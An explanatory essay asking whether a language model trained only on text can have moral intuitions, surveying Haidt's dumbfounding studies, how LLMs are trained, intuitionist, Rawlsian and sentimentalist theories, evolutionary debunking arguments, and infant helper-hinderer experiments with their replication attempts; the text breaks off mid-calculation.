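# Can a model trained only on text acquire moral intuitions?

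## The question and the argument behind it

Moral intuitions are judgements or impressions about right and wrong that come to mind without conscious reasoning from other beliefs. Philosophers use them as evidence for and against ethical theories, and psychologists study how they arise. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) presented short stories to 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States. In one story, a car kills a family's dog outside their house. The family have heard that dog tastes good, so they cut up the body, cook it and eat it for dinner. Most of the adults said that seeing this would bother them, but far fewer thought it would be wrong in every country. Haidt later wrote in *The Righteous Mind* that the well-educated people in his studies typically felt a flash of disgust, then hesitantly searched for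 a verdict and for reasons.

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns first from an enormous body of writing. It has never eaten anything or lived with a dog, but people have written a great deal about dogs, meals, loyalty and disgust, often taking the usual reactions for granted. The model's lack of experience may seem to rule out the intuitions that readers of the story have. Whether a model trained only on text can acquire moral intuitions depends partly on what counts as having one.

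### What a moral intuition is

Philosophers disagree about what sort of mental state an intuition is. *Intuitionism in Ethics*, Bedke's encyclopedia survey, describes several accounts. On one, intuitions are beliefs in self-evident propositions, which a person can justifiably believe just by understanding them properly. On another, they are "seemings", states in which something appears true, as a stick half in water appears bent. The stick still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, and a moral intuition can likewise persist after a person stops believing it. Some psychologists treat intuitions as fast, automatic emotional responses. The wording "judgement or impression" is broad enough to cover all of these.

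Affect is the general term for emotion and bodily feeling, including their pleasant or unpleasant quality, which psychologists call valence. A gut feeling is an intuition that arrives with an emotional or bodily reaction, but not every intuition is a gut feeling. Most people find it obvious that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Bedke thinks it unlikely that sentiment produces this intuition, and finds it more plausible that sentiment is involved in judgements about acts, such as the judgement that rape is wrong.

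Intuitions are close to, but not the same as, considered judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes the political philosopher John Rawls, who described considered judgements as those most likely to show our moral capacities "without distortion". A verdict blurted out in anger is an intuition but not a considered judgement, while one worked out slowly and now held with calm confidence may be a considered judgement but not an intuition. Considered judgements are the usual input to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting moral principles and judgements about cases to each other until they agree. Some writers also call this input "intuitions", although Rawls avoided the word in this context, according to the encyclopedia.

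A moral emotion, such as guilt, indignation or disgust at what someone has done, can occur without a moral verdict. Haidt's typical educated reader finds the family's meal disgusting and thinks they should have buried the dog, but does not call eating it morally wrong. But the boundary between moral emotion and intuition is not settled. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, whose view Bedke discusses, holds that indignation already presents an act as unjust. If so, the emotion is itself the intuition.

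An instinct is an unlearned disposition, such as pulling back from a foul smell, and having one need not involve seeing anything as right or wrong. The nineteenth-century moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick warned against mistaking blind impulses for intuitions. An intuition may grow out of an instinct, but upbringing shapes many intuitions. Haidt and colleagues found that people's readiness to condemn harmless acts described in stories varied strongly with social class.

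People often describe such reactions as pre-linguistic, which can mean either that they are present before a person learns language or that they work in an adult without words. A reaction can be pre-linguistic in the second sense without being so in the first. In another of the 1993 stories, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. An adult may wince at this before any sentence has formed in the mind, but children have to learn what a flag stands for, and they learn it largely through talk. Language therefore helped to build the reaction, even if it no longer takes part in it.

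The most often cited evidence for wordless reactions in adults is moral dumbfounding, in which people hold firmly to a moral judgement but cannot give a reason for it. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) describes how people respond to a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with two forms of contraception and no regrets. Most condemn the act immediately. They then offer reasons that the story has already ruled out, and many end by saying that they just know it is wrong. These responses suggest a wordless reaction, but they do not prove that words played no part, since people also forget where they learned things.

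### How a language model is made

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the standard procedure for training a language model. Developers collect text from the web, books and reference works, and software splits it into sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The collected text often contains trillions of tokens. The model is a network with anywhere from millions to more than a trillion adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random.

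Pretraining then repeats one exercise. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training program shifts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. It then adds that token to the text, whatever the network had predicted, and the network predicts the next one. After "The family buried their", the token "dog" should end up with a higher probability than "spoon".

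Nobody marks anything as right or wrong during this stage. If the network learns something about morality, it does so because that helps it predict what people write. Human values still enter through the choice of text. Developers favour sources they consider good and try to filter out hate speech, with mixed results, according to van Duijn and colleagues.

The result is a base model, which continues text. Given the dog story and asked whether the family did wrong, it might answer, or it might add a second question, as if the passage came from an exam paper. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on example answers, on ratings from people or other models, and on rewards for outputs that meet some standard.

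Text-only training, in the strict sense, means adjusting a network to predict the next piece of written text, with no images, sounds, actions or human ratings. Most leading models of 2026 don't qualify, because they also learn from images, ratings and rewards. Only some base models are strictly text-only. The vocabulary has shifted with the technology, and van Duijn and colleagues use "LLM" for either language-only systems or ones that also process images and tool commands, depending on context. Companies seldom publish their full training procedure, so researchers can best check whether training was text-only with fully open models such as Pythia and OLMo, for which every element of the training is public.

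This limits what a test of a commercial chatbot can show. If a chatbot condemns the family, it may have learned to do so from text or from the people who rated its answers. If it declines to condemn them, post-training may have suppressed a verdict that the base model would have given. Failures are a little more informative than successes. If a model lacks some capacity after learning from text, images and ratings, that is some evidence that text alone would not have been enough, unless later training removed a capacity the model had already acquired.

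### The sceptical argument

The case for doubt, as reconstructed here, has four premises: one about ethics, one about human psychology, and two about language models.

1. Most ethical theories rely on moral intuitions.
2. Human moral intuitions depend on evaluative reactions that are not made of words.
3. Text does not carry those reactions.
4. A model trained only on text has nothing else from which to form them.

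So a model trained only on text lacks moral intuitions.

The conclusion depends only on premises 2 to 4. Premise 1 shows why the conclusion matters. In the practice that Bedke describes, philosophers begin with what seems true, look for the theory that best explains the pattern, and sometimes give up a few of their initial intuitions. A model without intuitions could repeat the results of this work but would have no starting point of its own. If ethics could instead be derived from reason alone, as Immanuel Kant hoped, a model's lack of intuitions would matter much less.

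The best-known support for premise 2 is Haidt's social intuitionist model, which holds that quick intuitions cause moral judgements and that reasoning usually comes afterwards, often to persuade other people. Haidt offered the model in 2001 as a plausible alternative to the dominant view, not as an established fact. The dominant view owed most to the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who described moral reasoning as a conscious process that uses ordinary moral language. If Kohlberg was right about most moral judgement, premise 2 is false and text is close to ideal material for learning morality. The word "depend" is also ambiguous, because people might need wordless reactions every time they judge or only while they are learning to judge. If they need them only while learning, a woman who lost all affect at forty might still make the moral judgements she had learned through it.

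Premise 3 is hard to deny if it means only that text has no feelings. But text might still hold enough traces of people's reactions for a reader, or a network, to work out what would provoke them, just as a rainfall record can support a forecast. When Haidt and colleagues asked people to justify their answers, some simply restated the rule, for example that it is wrong to eat your dog. Such a sentence records the person's judgment, though it contains neither the feeling nor an argument.

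A sceptic can reply that traces are not enough without grounding, which is the connection of a word or concept to perception, action or bodily feeling, and not just to other words. A child may learn "disgusting" while tasting sour milk, whereas a text-only model learns the word only from how it is used with other words.

Premise 4 relies on the fact that a network starts with random weights. Unlike an infant, a new network has no body and no brain shaped by evolution, so whatever it acquires must come from the text and from the design of the network and its training. For a strict base model, this is a secure claim about the raw material, but it leaves open what a network can build from that material. It does not apply to a chatbot that has also learned from images and ratings.

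The four premises also leave a gap, because premise 2 is about how people acquire moral intuitions and the conclusion is about machines. To reach that conclusion, a sceptic has to assume that moral intuitions can't be acquired in any other way, and how plausible this is depends on what counts as a moral intuition.

### Three senses of having an intuition

A model has moral intuitions in the verdict sense if it judges both new and familiar cases as people do. New cases matter because a model could answer familiar ones from memory. The dog story, for example, has been in print since 1993, so a model's training text may include both the story and people's answers to it.

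In the role sense, a model has an intuition if it has an internal state that does what a gut feeling does in people. On Haidt's account, a gut feeling comes before the reasons, produces the verdict, and persists even when all the reasons have failed. Kauppinen would add that it moves a person to act. A model's answers cannot establish that it has such a state, because a different process could produce the same answers. Researchers have to examine the network's internal workings, and preferably alter them to see whether the verdicts change.

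In the feeling sense, an intuition requires conscious experience. A model would have the intuition about the dog in this sense only if it felt something, presumably unpleasant, when considering the meal.

Some of these can be present without the others. A program that matched every story to the nearest one in a database of survey answers would often give the human verdict without containing anything that worked like a gut feeling. A network might contain a state that determined its verdicts before it produced any reasons, and still feel nothing. Haidt's educated reader feels the flash of disgust but withholds the verdict.

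The sceptical argument can therefore succeed in one sense and fail in another. To show that a model cannot reach human verdicts, it needs a very strong form of premise 3, in which text lacks both the feelings and any record good enough to predict what they lead people to say. In the feeling sense, it needs a much weaker form of premise 3, because predicting perfectly who will be disgusted is not the same as feeling disgust. But it still needs the claim that a system cannot come to feel anything by learning from words. In the role sense, whether the argument succeeds is an empirical question that depends on whether learning to predict text leads a network to form states that work as gut feelings do.

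Which of these failures would matter for ethics depends on how ethical theories use intuitions. If intuitions serve only as reliable verdicts for testing principles, a model that felt nothing could supply them. But if an intuition counts as evidence because something seems true to the person who has it, a model that had only the verdicts would be passing on other people's evidence.

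## How ethical theories use intuitions

A surgeon has five patients who will die within days unless each receives a different organ. A healthy man whose organs would suit all five comes in for a check-up. The surgeon could kill him, pass the death off as natural, and use his organs to save the five. Most people find this plainly wrong. Bedke suggests that many consequentialists, who think the right act is the one with the best outcome, probably find it intuitively wrong too, even if their theory has persuaded them that it isn't.

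Philosophers use this reaction in several ways. Some treat it, or a principle behind it, as something a person can know without argument. Others treat it as data, which a good theory should fit but can sometimes overrule. Sentimentalists think that feelings of approval and disapproval are part of our moral judgements or intuitions, so for them the reaction is part of seeing the killing as wrong. The first premise of the sceptical argument, that most ethical theories rely on moral intuitions, could be true in any of these ways, but a judge equipped to use intuitions in one way might not be equipped to use them in the others.

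### Intuitions as foundations

Someone who defends a moral claim usually appeals to another claim, and a critic can then ask for a defence of that one. Ethical intuitionists hold that this chain of defences can end with moral truths people know without inferring them from anything else. The school was active in Britain from the late seventeenth century to the middle of the twentieth, and its members disagreed about which truths these were.

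W. D. Ross, whose work has most influenced the current debate, appealed in 1930 to the "plain man", who thinks he ought to keep a promise because he made it, not because keeping it will do the most good. Ross listed seven basic duties: fidelity (which includes keeping promises), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (not harming others). He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each counts in favour of an act but another may outweigh it. He thought that people come to see these principles through particular cases, and that the principles then need no more proof than mathematical axioms.

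In the surgeon's case, Ross's duty of beneficence favours saving the five, and his duty of non-maleficence counts against killing the one. Ross thought it self-evident that both duties matter, but not how much each weighs, so the surgeon has to judge between them. The strong reaction to the case is therefore not one of the foundations of Ross's theory. H. A. Prichard, another twentieth-century intuitionist, came closer to treating it as a foundation. He held that people grasp their particular obligations as immediately as they grasp that a three-sided figure must have three angles.

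Henry Sidgwick set stricter conditions for a proposition to count as self-evident with the highest certainty available: it must be clear and precise, still seem evident after careful reflection, and be consistent with everything else accepted as self-evident, and other people, or at least the experts, must not deny it. He then examined the rules of common-sense morality at length. *Sidgwick's Philosophical Intuitions* recounts that he concluded none of them even looked like an axiom, because they were unclear or, once made clear, open to dispute or in conflict with one another.

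The principles that passed Sidgwick's test were much more abstract. He thought it self-evident that one person's good matters as much as any other's, and that a rational person should aim at the good in general and not just at some part of it. From these axioms and some further claims about what is good, he argued for hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Applied directly to the surgeon, that theory favours killing the healthy man, unless the risk of discovery or some other bad effect outweighs the four extra lives. So an intuitionist can use one intuition to reject a verdict that other people find just as intuitive.

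A self-evident truth may not be obvious. The philosopher Robert Audi gives the example that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, which can take a moment to see. He defines a self-evident truth as one that a person is justified in believing if they adequately understand it, and knows if they believe it on that basis. Stratton-Lake writes in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding* that this account improves on earlier ones because it requires only that understanding justify belief, not that it compel belief. A thoughtful person could therefore understand one of Ross's principles and still doubt it.

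It is hard to explain how understanding alone could justify a moral belief. Anyone who understands the word "vixen" can tell that vixens are female, because that is part of what the word means. But "there is a duty to keep promises" does not seem true by definition. Audi suggests that moral concepts can contain others in a looser way, so that a person who fully grasps what a moral reason is can see, on reflection, that avoiding someone's agony is one. Bedke objects that this turns too many moral mistakes into conceptual ones. People who reject the duty to keep promises may be wrong about morality, but they do not seem confused about the concepts involved, as someone who denied that vixens are female would be.

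Michael Huemer bases his version of intuitionism on how things seem, rather than on self-evidence. According to his principle of Phenomenal Conservatism, if something seems true to you and you believe it for that reason, your belief has some justification, which further information may defeat. Huemer's essay *Revisionary Intuitionism* applies this principle to ordinary moral duties, which we can justifiably accept because they seem right, until someone gives a specific reason for doubt. So if the surgeon's act seems wrong to someone, they have some justification for believing that it is, even without a theory of why. Huemer thinks that culture, evolution, self-interest and strong emotion can all distort intuitions, so he puts more trust in formal ones, such as those about the logic of "better than". The horror people feel at the surgeon's act may therefore be a reason to be cautious about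 the intuition that it is wrong.

Critics think the principle makes beliefs too easy to justify. It implies that if a demon had planted all our moral appearances at random, we would still be justified in trusting them, as long as we didn't know about the demon. Some philosophers therefore add that an appearance must come from a reliable process to justify a belief.

### Intuitions as data

In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, no intuition has to be certain. The method starts with the judgements a person already makes about particular cases or general principles. Suppose a woman thinks that the surgeon must not kill the healthy man. She also thinks that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from a track where it would kill five people to one where it would kill one person.

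She begins by setting aside judgements that she made in poor conditions. Rawls requires her to be reasonably well informed, not upset or frightened, and with nothing to gain or lose by her answer. If one of the five patients is her brother, her view of the surgeon does not count. Rawls would also drop judgements in which she has little confidence. Joseph Raz objected that a hesitant judgement might well be rejected later, but that this is no reason to exclude it at the start.

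Next she looks for principles that would yield the judgements she has left. "Save as many lives as possible" fits what she thinks about the trolley but not about the surgeon, and "Never kill an innocent person" has the opposite problem. She finds that both cases fit the principle that you may redirect an existing danger but may not use someone's body as the means of rescue.

If she stopped here, she would have reached what Rawls called a narrow reflective equilibrium, which is little more than a tidier version of her existing opinions. To reach a wide one, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant theories from psychology, economics or other fields. She might think about two more cases. In one, she can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. In the other, she can drop him onto the track by pulling a lever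 that opens a trapdoor. Her principle forbids both. If she objects to the push but not to the trapdoor, she must amend the principle or change her mind about one of the cases.

Norman Daniels, who developed the method after Rawls, added the condition that the background theories should have some support apart from the judgements they are supposed to back up. If the woman believed a theory about bodily rights only because of her verdict about the surgeon, citing the theory would add no support for that verdict.

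She goes back and forth in this way until her principles and judgements agree. Rawls treated even our firmest convictions as "provisional fixed points", so she may end up a utilitarian who has given up her original view of the surgeon, and she may change her mind again later.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most interpreters of reflective equilibrium think the resulting beliefs are justified by how they fit together, not by resting on a few secure ones. But a person's own judgements still control the process, because she won't adopt even an elegant principle unless it convinces her. Richard Brandt therefore complained that the method gives no reason to think a person's confident beliefs are credible, and that a coherent set of beliefs might still be fiction. Defenders answer that the long process of testing and revision justifies the beliefs. That process helps against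 careless prejudice, but a person could still start with appalling convictions and keep them throughout.

These steps do not require the initial judgements to be feelings. Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) looked for principles that would reproduce the considered judgements of "competent judges". The judgements had to be intuitive, but he meant only that the judge did not reach them by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles. They could follow a long inquiry into the facts. Rawls wrote that it was "immaterial" whether they were caused by an insight into moral facts or by an emotional attitude.

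In the same article, Rawls sets stricter conditions for the judge. Competent judges need sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, which they gain by living through what is at stake or, since nobody can live through everything, by imagining it. They must then weigh each interest as if it were their own. A judge who always gave the usual verdicts but could not appreciate what dying means to the patients would fail this test. Rawls would also have excluded the surgeon's case, because in 1951 he did not admit judgements about hypothetical cases. Later accounts of reflective equilibrium rely heavily on such judgements.

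### What kind of state an intuition is

People can have an intuition without the matching belief, like the consequentialist who still finds the surgeon's killing intuitively wrong. This is a problem for the simplest account of the reaction to the surgeon, which is that it is a belief. Kauppinen, in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, mentions a similar case from mathematics. A principle of early set theory, roughly that every condition picks out a set of the things that meet it, still seems true to many people who know that it is false. These people are not irrational in the way that someone with two contradictory beliefs is.

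Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson have instead treated intuitions as dispositions or attractions to believe something. This account fits the consequentialist well, since she may still feel tempted to condemn the surgeon. The main objection is that someone can be inclined to believe something without its seeming true. A gambler may be inclined to believe that red will come up next, but this does not seem true to him in the way that "nothing can be blue and yellow all over" seems true to most people.

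People who accept this objection usually say that intuitions are seemings, which they take to be conscious experiences. Williamson replies that he finds no such distinctive experience when he looks inward. Elijah Chudnoff, who defends seemings, compares an intuition to hearing a melody. Hearing a melody consists of hearing notes in a certain arrangement, and anyone who listened for the melody as an additional sound would miss it. This answers Williamson, but it does not by itself show that an intuition is more than an organised set of ordinary thoughts.

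Kauppinen accepts that intuitions are seemings, but he doubts that moral ones are purely intellectual. He is fairly convinced that giving money to beggars does them no good, yet when he walks past one on a rainy day, it sometimes seems to him that he ought to give, and he feels a pull to do it. The intuition that nothing is blue and yellow all over does not move anyone to act or make anyone's heart beat faster. This difference would be hard to explain if the two intuitions were the same kind of state and differed only in subject matter. Kauppinen concludes that intuitions about what is right or wrong are emotions.

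### Intuitions as feelings

Kauppinen starts from a 1751 passage in which David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to be healthy so that he can work, he works for money, and he wants money for the pleasure it brings. Hume thinks it absurd to ask for a further reason, since some things must be desirable for their own sake because they accord with human sentiment. Sentimentalists say something similar about morality. In their view, once everything about the surgeon's plan has been explained, we rely on sentiments such as disapproval to say what is wrong with it, and no deeper premise supports that judgment.

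Richard Price, an eighteenth-century intuitionist, rejected sentimentalism. He agreed that feelings often come with moral judgements, but held that we disapprove of an act because we see that it is wrong. In the surgeon's case, Price would say that we are horrified because we see that the killing is wrong. A sentimentalist would say that we would not have seen it as wrong without horror or a similar feeling.

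Later sentimentalists disagree about how feeling and judgement are related. Sabine Roeser thinks that moral emotions contain judgements and can give people access to objective moral truths. Christine Tappolet also thinks that people need emotions to discover values, but denies that emotions involve judgements. James Hutton argues that moral experiences consist of emotions. His evidence is that emotions are present in the most compelling cases of moral experience and that the two vary together. Hutton's theory would predict this pattern, but Price could also expect it if seeing that something is wrong reliably causes distress.

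Kauppinen separates intuitions from moral beliefs. He argues that an emotion makes its object seem a certain way, so a flight can seem dangerous to a frightened passenger who believes that flying is safe. A sentiment is moral, rather than personal, when we expect other people to share it. Kauppinen resents people who drive slowly in good weather, but he doesn't expect anyone else to. When another driver cuts in front of him, his anger is moral because he expects other people to blame the driver too. On his view, for the killing to seem wrong to us is for us to be indignant at the surgeon and expect everyone else to be. To be trustworthy, the response should come from what Hume called the common point of view, in which we set aside our own interests and attachments.

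One objection is that many people condemn the surgeon calmly. Kauppinen replies that there are calm passions, which have little noticeable feel but still present an act as wrong. He also grants that an intuition can fade. After reading about the footbridge 468 times, he says, he may no longer have the intuition that pushing the man is wrong, only an attraction to the belief. This concession weakens his claim to explain how philosophers work. Philosophers know their favourite examples very well, so if he is right, they may often be relying on this kind of attraction rather than on an intuition.

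A second objection is that the emotion might merely accompany an intellectual intuition, as Price thought. Kauppinen's modest reply is that some moral intuitions are emotions, even if others are intellectual. His bolder reply compares wrongness to being funny. Someone with no sense of humour can learn from other people that *The Simpsons* is funny, but it will never seem funny to them. If wrongness likewise depends on the responses of people who take up the common point of view, then someone who lacks those responses could infer that an act is wrong, but it could not seem wrong to them.

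The sceptic's case depends heavily on which reply is right. If the bold reply is right, a judge without sentiments can have no intuitions about right and wrong, although it could have moral beliefs. Kauppinen allows that psychopaths may make genuine moral judgements as ordinary beliefs that do not move them. But the bold reply assumes a disputed theory of what wrongness is, and the modest reply leaves open the possibility of intuitions that are not emotions.

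### What each theory requires of the judge

None of these philosophers sorted intuitions into the verdict, role and feeling senses, so the classification below requires some interpretation. Huemer is the hardest to classify. Defenders of seemings usually describe them as conscious experiences, so his theory requires the feeling sense, although the experience does not have to be emotional. The role sense would be enough if an unconscious state that produced verdicts and resisted argument could also count as a seeming. Sidgwick and Ross require the judge to understand the principle as well as give the right verdict.

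| Theory | The surgeon's case | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick's axioms | Killing may be right if it does the most good | Verdict sense for a few abstract principles, plus understanding |
| Ross's duties, with Audi's account of self-evidence | Two self-evident duties conflict, and judgement must decide | Verdict sense, plus understanding |
| Huemer's seemings | The killing seems wrong, which gives some justification for believing that it is | Feeling sense, but not necessarily emotion |
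| Rawls's reflective equilibrium | The judgement counts, but is open to revision | Verdict sense, plus sympathetic knowledge in the 1951 version |
| Sentimentalism about judgement, in Hume's tradition | Disapproval is part of judging the killing wrong | Feeling sense, or role sense if an unfelt sentiment is enough |
| Kauppinen's theory | Indignation presents the killing as wrong | Feeling sense for an intuition, neither role nor feeling for a moral belief |

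The requirements in the last column create a problem for the sceptical argument. Premise 1 is easiest to defend if "moral intuition" covers everything in the table, including Sidgwick's axioms. Premise 2, that human moral intuitions depend on non-verbal evaluative reactions, is most plausible for reactions like the horror at the surgeon. It is much less plausible for the thought that one person's good matters as much as another's, which people may reach by argument and against their inclinations. A sceptic using both premises has to show that the intuitions ethics needs are the same ones that depend on non-verbal reactions. Sentimentalists can say that they are, but Sidgwick and Audi would disagree.

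### Theorists who distrust intuitions

Some philosophers think that ethics should rely less on intuitions about cases. Joshua Greene used brain scans and reaction times to argue that judgements such as "don't push the man off the footbridge" come mainly from fast emotional processes, while judgements that favour saving the greater number come mainly from deliberation. Peter Singer drew on this kind of research in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) to argue that if our intuitions are the "biological residue of our evolutionary history", it is unclear why they should have any authority over what we ought to do.

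Singer explains the trolley cases by arguing that evolution gave us a strong aversion to killing at close quarters, which our ancestors could do, but no special response to killing by switching a trolley to another track, which they could not. He does not think it matters morally whether a method of killing was available a million years ago. The same argument could be a reason to distrust our intuition about the surgeon, who would kill a man in front of him with his own hands. In *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, Singer (2005) concluded that philosophers should not use reflective equilibrium to test moral theories at all.

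Another reason to distrust intuitions is that answers can shift with the wording of a question. In a 1996 study by Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill, people on average slightly disagreed with switching the trolley when the wording mentioned the death of the one, and slightly agreed when it mentioned the saving of the five. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong infers that moral intuitions in general have a large chance of error, and that nobody should rely on one without checking it. Bedke replies that the participants rated their approval of an action, which may not reveal what seemed true to them, and that effects found in a few cases may not extend to all. He adds that a change in the strength of approval is not always a change of verdict, but this point is weaker for the 1996 study because the average moved from disagreement to agreement.

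Singer's argument also relies on an intuition, that the difference between pushing a man and pulling a lever is morally irrelevant. Brain scans may show that people respond differently to the two, but they cannot show that the difference is irrelevant. Selim Berker made this point against Greene and Singer in 2009, and it seems right. It does not refute Singer, who may reasonably trust an abstract intuition over one about a particular case, as Sidgwick did. But he then needs a reason to think the abstract intuition is more reliable, and the history of our emotions does not provide one.

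Defenders of reflective equilibrium say that the method can take Singer's evidence into account. The woman who condemned the surgeon could treat his evolutionary story as a background theory and, if she found it convincing, lower her confidence in her verdict. *Fresh Air?*, a reply to Greene, argues that reflective equilibrium can accommodate his findings if they discredit only some intuitions, but that if they discredit all intuitions, they lead to scepticism about rational argument in ethics, whichever method we use.

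Singer complained that a method that can absorb every criticism is "close to vacuous". T. M. Scanlon granted much of this, but pointed out that reflective equilibrium forbids excluding a whole class of considered judgements before the inquiry begins. Singer and Scanlon therefore disagree about the method if Singer wants to exclude intuitions about cases from the start. If he only predicts that people will reject those intuitions once everyone has heard the evidence, the two agree.

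Sharon Street's 2006 evolutionary argument applies more broadly, to moral beliefs in general and not just intuitions about cases. She argues against moral realism, here the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. People tend to believe, for example, that they have special reason to care for their children. Natural selection would favour that tendency whether or not the belief was true, since parents who have it leave more surviving descendants. If many of our moral beliefs arose this way, a realist has to explain why they would match the independent truths, and luck is not a satisfying explanation.

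Philosophers disagree about what is supposed to undermine our moral beliefs. It might be that we would have held them even if they had been false, that they are unlikely to be true, or that moral facts play no part in explaining why we hold them. In each case, a realist who reached moral beliefs without relying on intuitions would face the same problem. Someone persuaded by Street can keep the intuitions and give up realism. If moral truths depend on our attitudes, it is less surprising that attitudes shaped by evolution are a guide to them.

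Utilitarians therefore need intuitions. A utilitarian who tells the surgeon to go ahead assumes that each of the six lives counts equally and that the number saved is what matters. Facts about organs and survival rates cannot establish either assumption.

Kantians have more hope of avoiding intuition. Kant's procedure is, roughly, to test whether you could will that everyone act on your principle. A Kantian might reject the surgeon's plan because the healthy man could not accept a principle that treats him as a source of organs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists this procedure among the ways philosophers have represented an impartial moral point of view. But someone may still ask why we should follow this procedure. A Kantian who uses reflective equilibrium would answer that it fits our considered judgements, and would therefore be relying on intuitions after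 all.

Some philosophers still pursue Kant's hope of deriving ethics from reason alone. If one succeeded, at least one ethical theory would need no moral intuitions, which is why the word in premise 1 is "most" and not "all". Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks that nobody can convincingly derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, and that we have little choice but to appeal to human judgement somewhere. Many philosophers would agree, but this judgement need not be a gut feeling.

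## Moral evaluation in infants who cannot yet speak

Premise 2 says that human moral intuitions depend on evaluative reactions not made of words. Finding such reactions in babies who cannot yet speak would support it. A six-month-old cannot answer questions about right and wrong, so psychologists infer what babies prefer from what they reach for and how long they look at things.

### The hill experiment

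The best-known evidence comes from a puppet show at Yale, which Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom described in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Babies sat on a parent's lap in front of a green slope. The climber, a wooden block with large plastic eyes, went partway up twice and slid back each time. On the third attempt, either one block pushed it to the top from behind or a different block pushed it down to the bottom. The babies watched the two events alternately until they looked for only half as long as at the start, or until they had seen 14 events.

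An experimenter then offered each baby the helper and the hinderer and noted which one the baby reached for. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper, and so did all 12 six-month-olds. Which block played the helper varied from baby to baby, so a preference for one shape or colour could not explain the result.

The babies might still have just liked upward pushes. To check this, the researchers showed other babies the same pushes, but the block being pushed had no eyes and never moved by itself, so there was nobody to help or hinder. Only four of 12 six-month-olds chose the block that pushed it up, and the ten-month-olds had no clear preference either.

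It was also unclear whether the babies were drawn to the helper or put off by the hinderer. In a further experiment, each baby chose between a neutral block and either the helper or the hinderer. The neutral block had travelled along the same path without touching the climber. At each age, seven of the eight babies offered the helper chose it over the neutral block, and seven of the eight offered the hinderer chose the neutral block instead. The groups were tiny, but the results were consistent across all four, which suggests both attraction to the helper and aversion to the hinderer.

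Hamlin and colleagues took their findings as evidence that the capacity to evaluate others by their behaviour is universal and unlearned. This goes well beyond the data, because by six months adults have fed and comforted a baby hundreds of times, and the baby may have learned from this, without any words, that some individuals are good to be near.

### Bouncing, collisions and gaze

When the climber reached the top of the hill, it bounced up and down and rattled against the stage, but it did not do this when the hinderer pushed it to the bottom. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association*, proposed that babies enjoy the bouncing and dislike seeing blocks collide. Babies would then associate the hinderer only with a collision and the neutral block with neither event. They would associate the helper with both, but would like the bouncing more than they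 disliked the collision. This would account for every choice in the 2007 experiment without any evaluation of helping.

They tested the idea on ten-month-olds. Without the bouncing, seven of eight chose the neutral block over the helper. They then showed the helper and hinderer to three groups of 16. When the climber bounced at the top, 12 babies chose the helper. When it bounced at the bottom, after the hinderer had pushed it down, 12 chose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, the babies split eight and eight. The helper gave the same help in all three versions, so babies who cared about help should have preferred the helper every time.

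In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) replied that Scarf's climber did not look as if it wanted to get to the top. In her own show, the climber's pupils were fixed so that it looked uphill, but in Scarf's the pupils were loose and dropped, so the climber often looked downhill. Scarf's climber also moved steadily and fast, with no sign of struggling, and started down the hill before the hinderer touched it. A baby who could not tell what the climber was trying to do would have no reason to see one block as helpful, and might choose by the bouncing instead.

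Hamlin showed the original videos from her laboratory and Scarf's to new babies aged six to 11 months. The climber bounced at the top in both. With her videos, 20 of 24 babies chose the helper, but with Scarf's only nine of 24 did. In a second experiment, she made one video in which the climber looked uphill but didn't bounce, and another in which it bounced but had loose pupils that didn't stay pointed uphill. Babies preferred the helper only when the climber looked uphill.

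This is good evidence against the bouncing explanation. But Hamlin had also used Scarf's own videos and failed to repeat Scarf's result, in which 12 of 16 babies had chosen the helper. Both laboratories drew conclusions from small groups, and the babies' choices could vary a lot from one sample to the next.

### Attempts to repeat the result

In a 2011 study by Hamlin and Wynn, a puppet struggled to open a transparent box with a toy inside. One puppet helped lift the lid and another slammed it shut. Afterwards, 75% of nine-month-olds reached for the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues repeated this study twice in Budapest (*Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, 2015), with 24 babies each time instead of the original 16. The first time, they followed the published method as closely as they could, and 15 of the 24 babies chose the helper. They then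 asked Hamlin for advice, and a new team repeated the study with new puppets, soft background music and her detailed script for offering the choice. This time, 12 of the 24 chose the helper.

In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill experiment with 32 babies in Budapest, all about 15 months old. They used animated videos made by Hamlin and her colleague Brandon Woo, sent Hamlin recordings of their practice sessions, and began only once she had confirmed that their procedure was close enough to the original. Sixteen of the babies chose the helper. When Woo and Hamlin had shown the same videos to 32 babies, 23 had chosen the helper. The climber in these videos looked uphill, so loose pupils cannot explain why the babies in Budapest had no preference. It also stood still at the end of both events, so the preference Woo and Hamlin found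 cannot have been a response to bouncing at the top.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the Budapest result if the true rate is 75%. Suppose that each baby independently has a 0.75 probability of choosing the helper. There are about 601 million ways to pick 16 babies out of 32, so the probability that exactly 16 choose the helper is

601,080,390 × 0.75¹⁶ × 0.25¹⁶ ≈ 0.0014.

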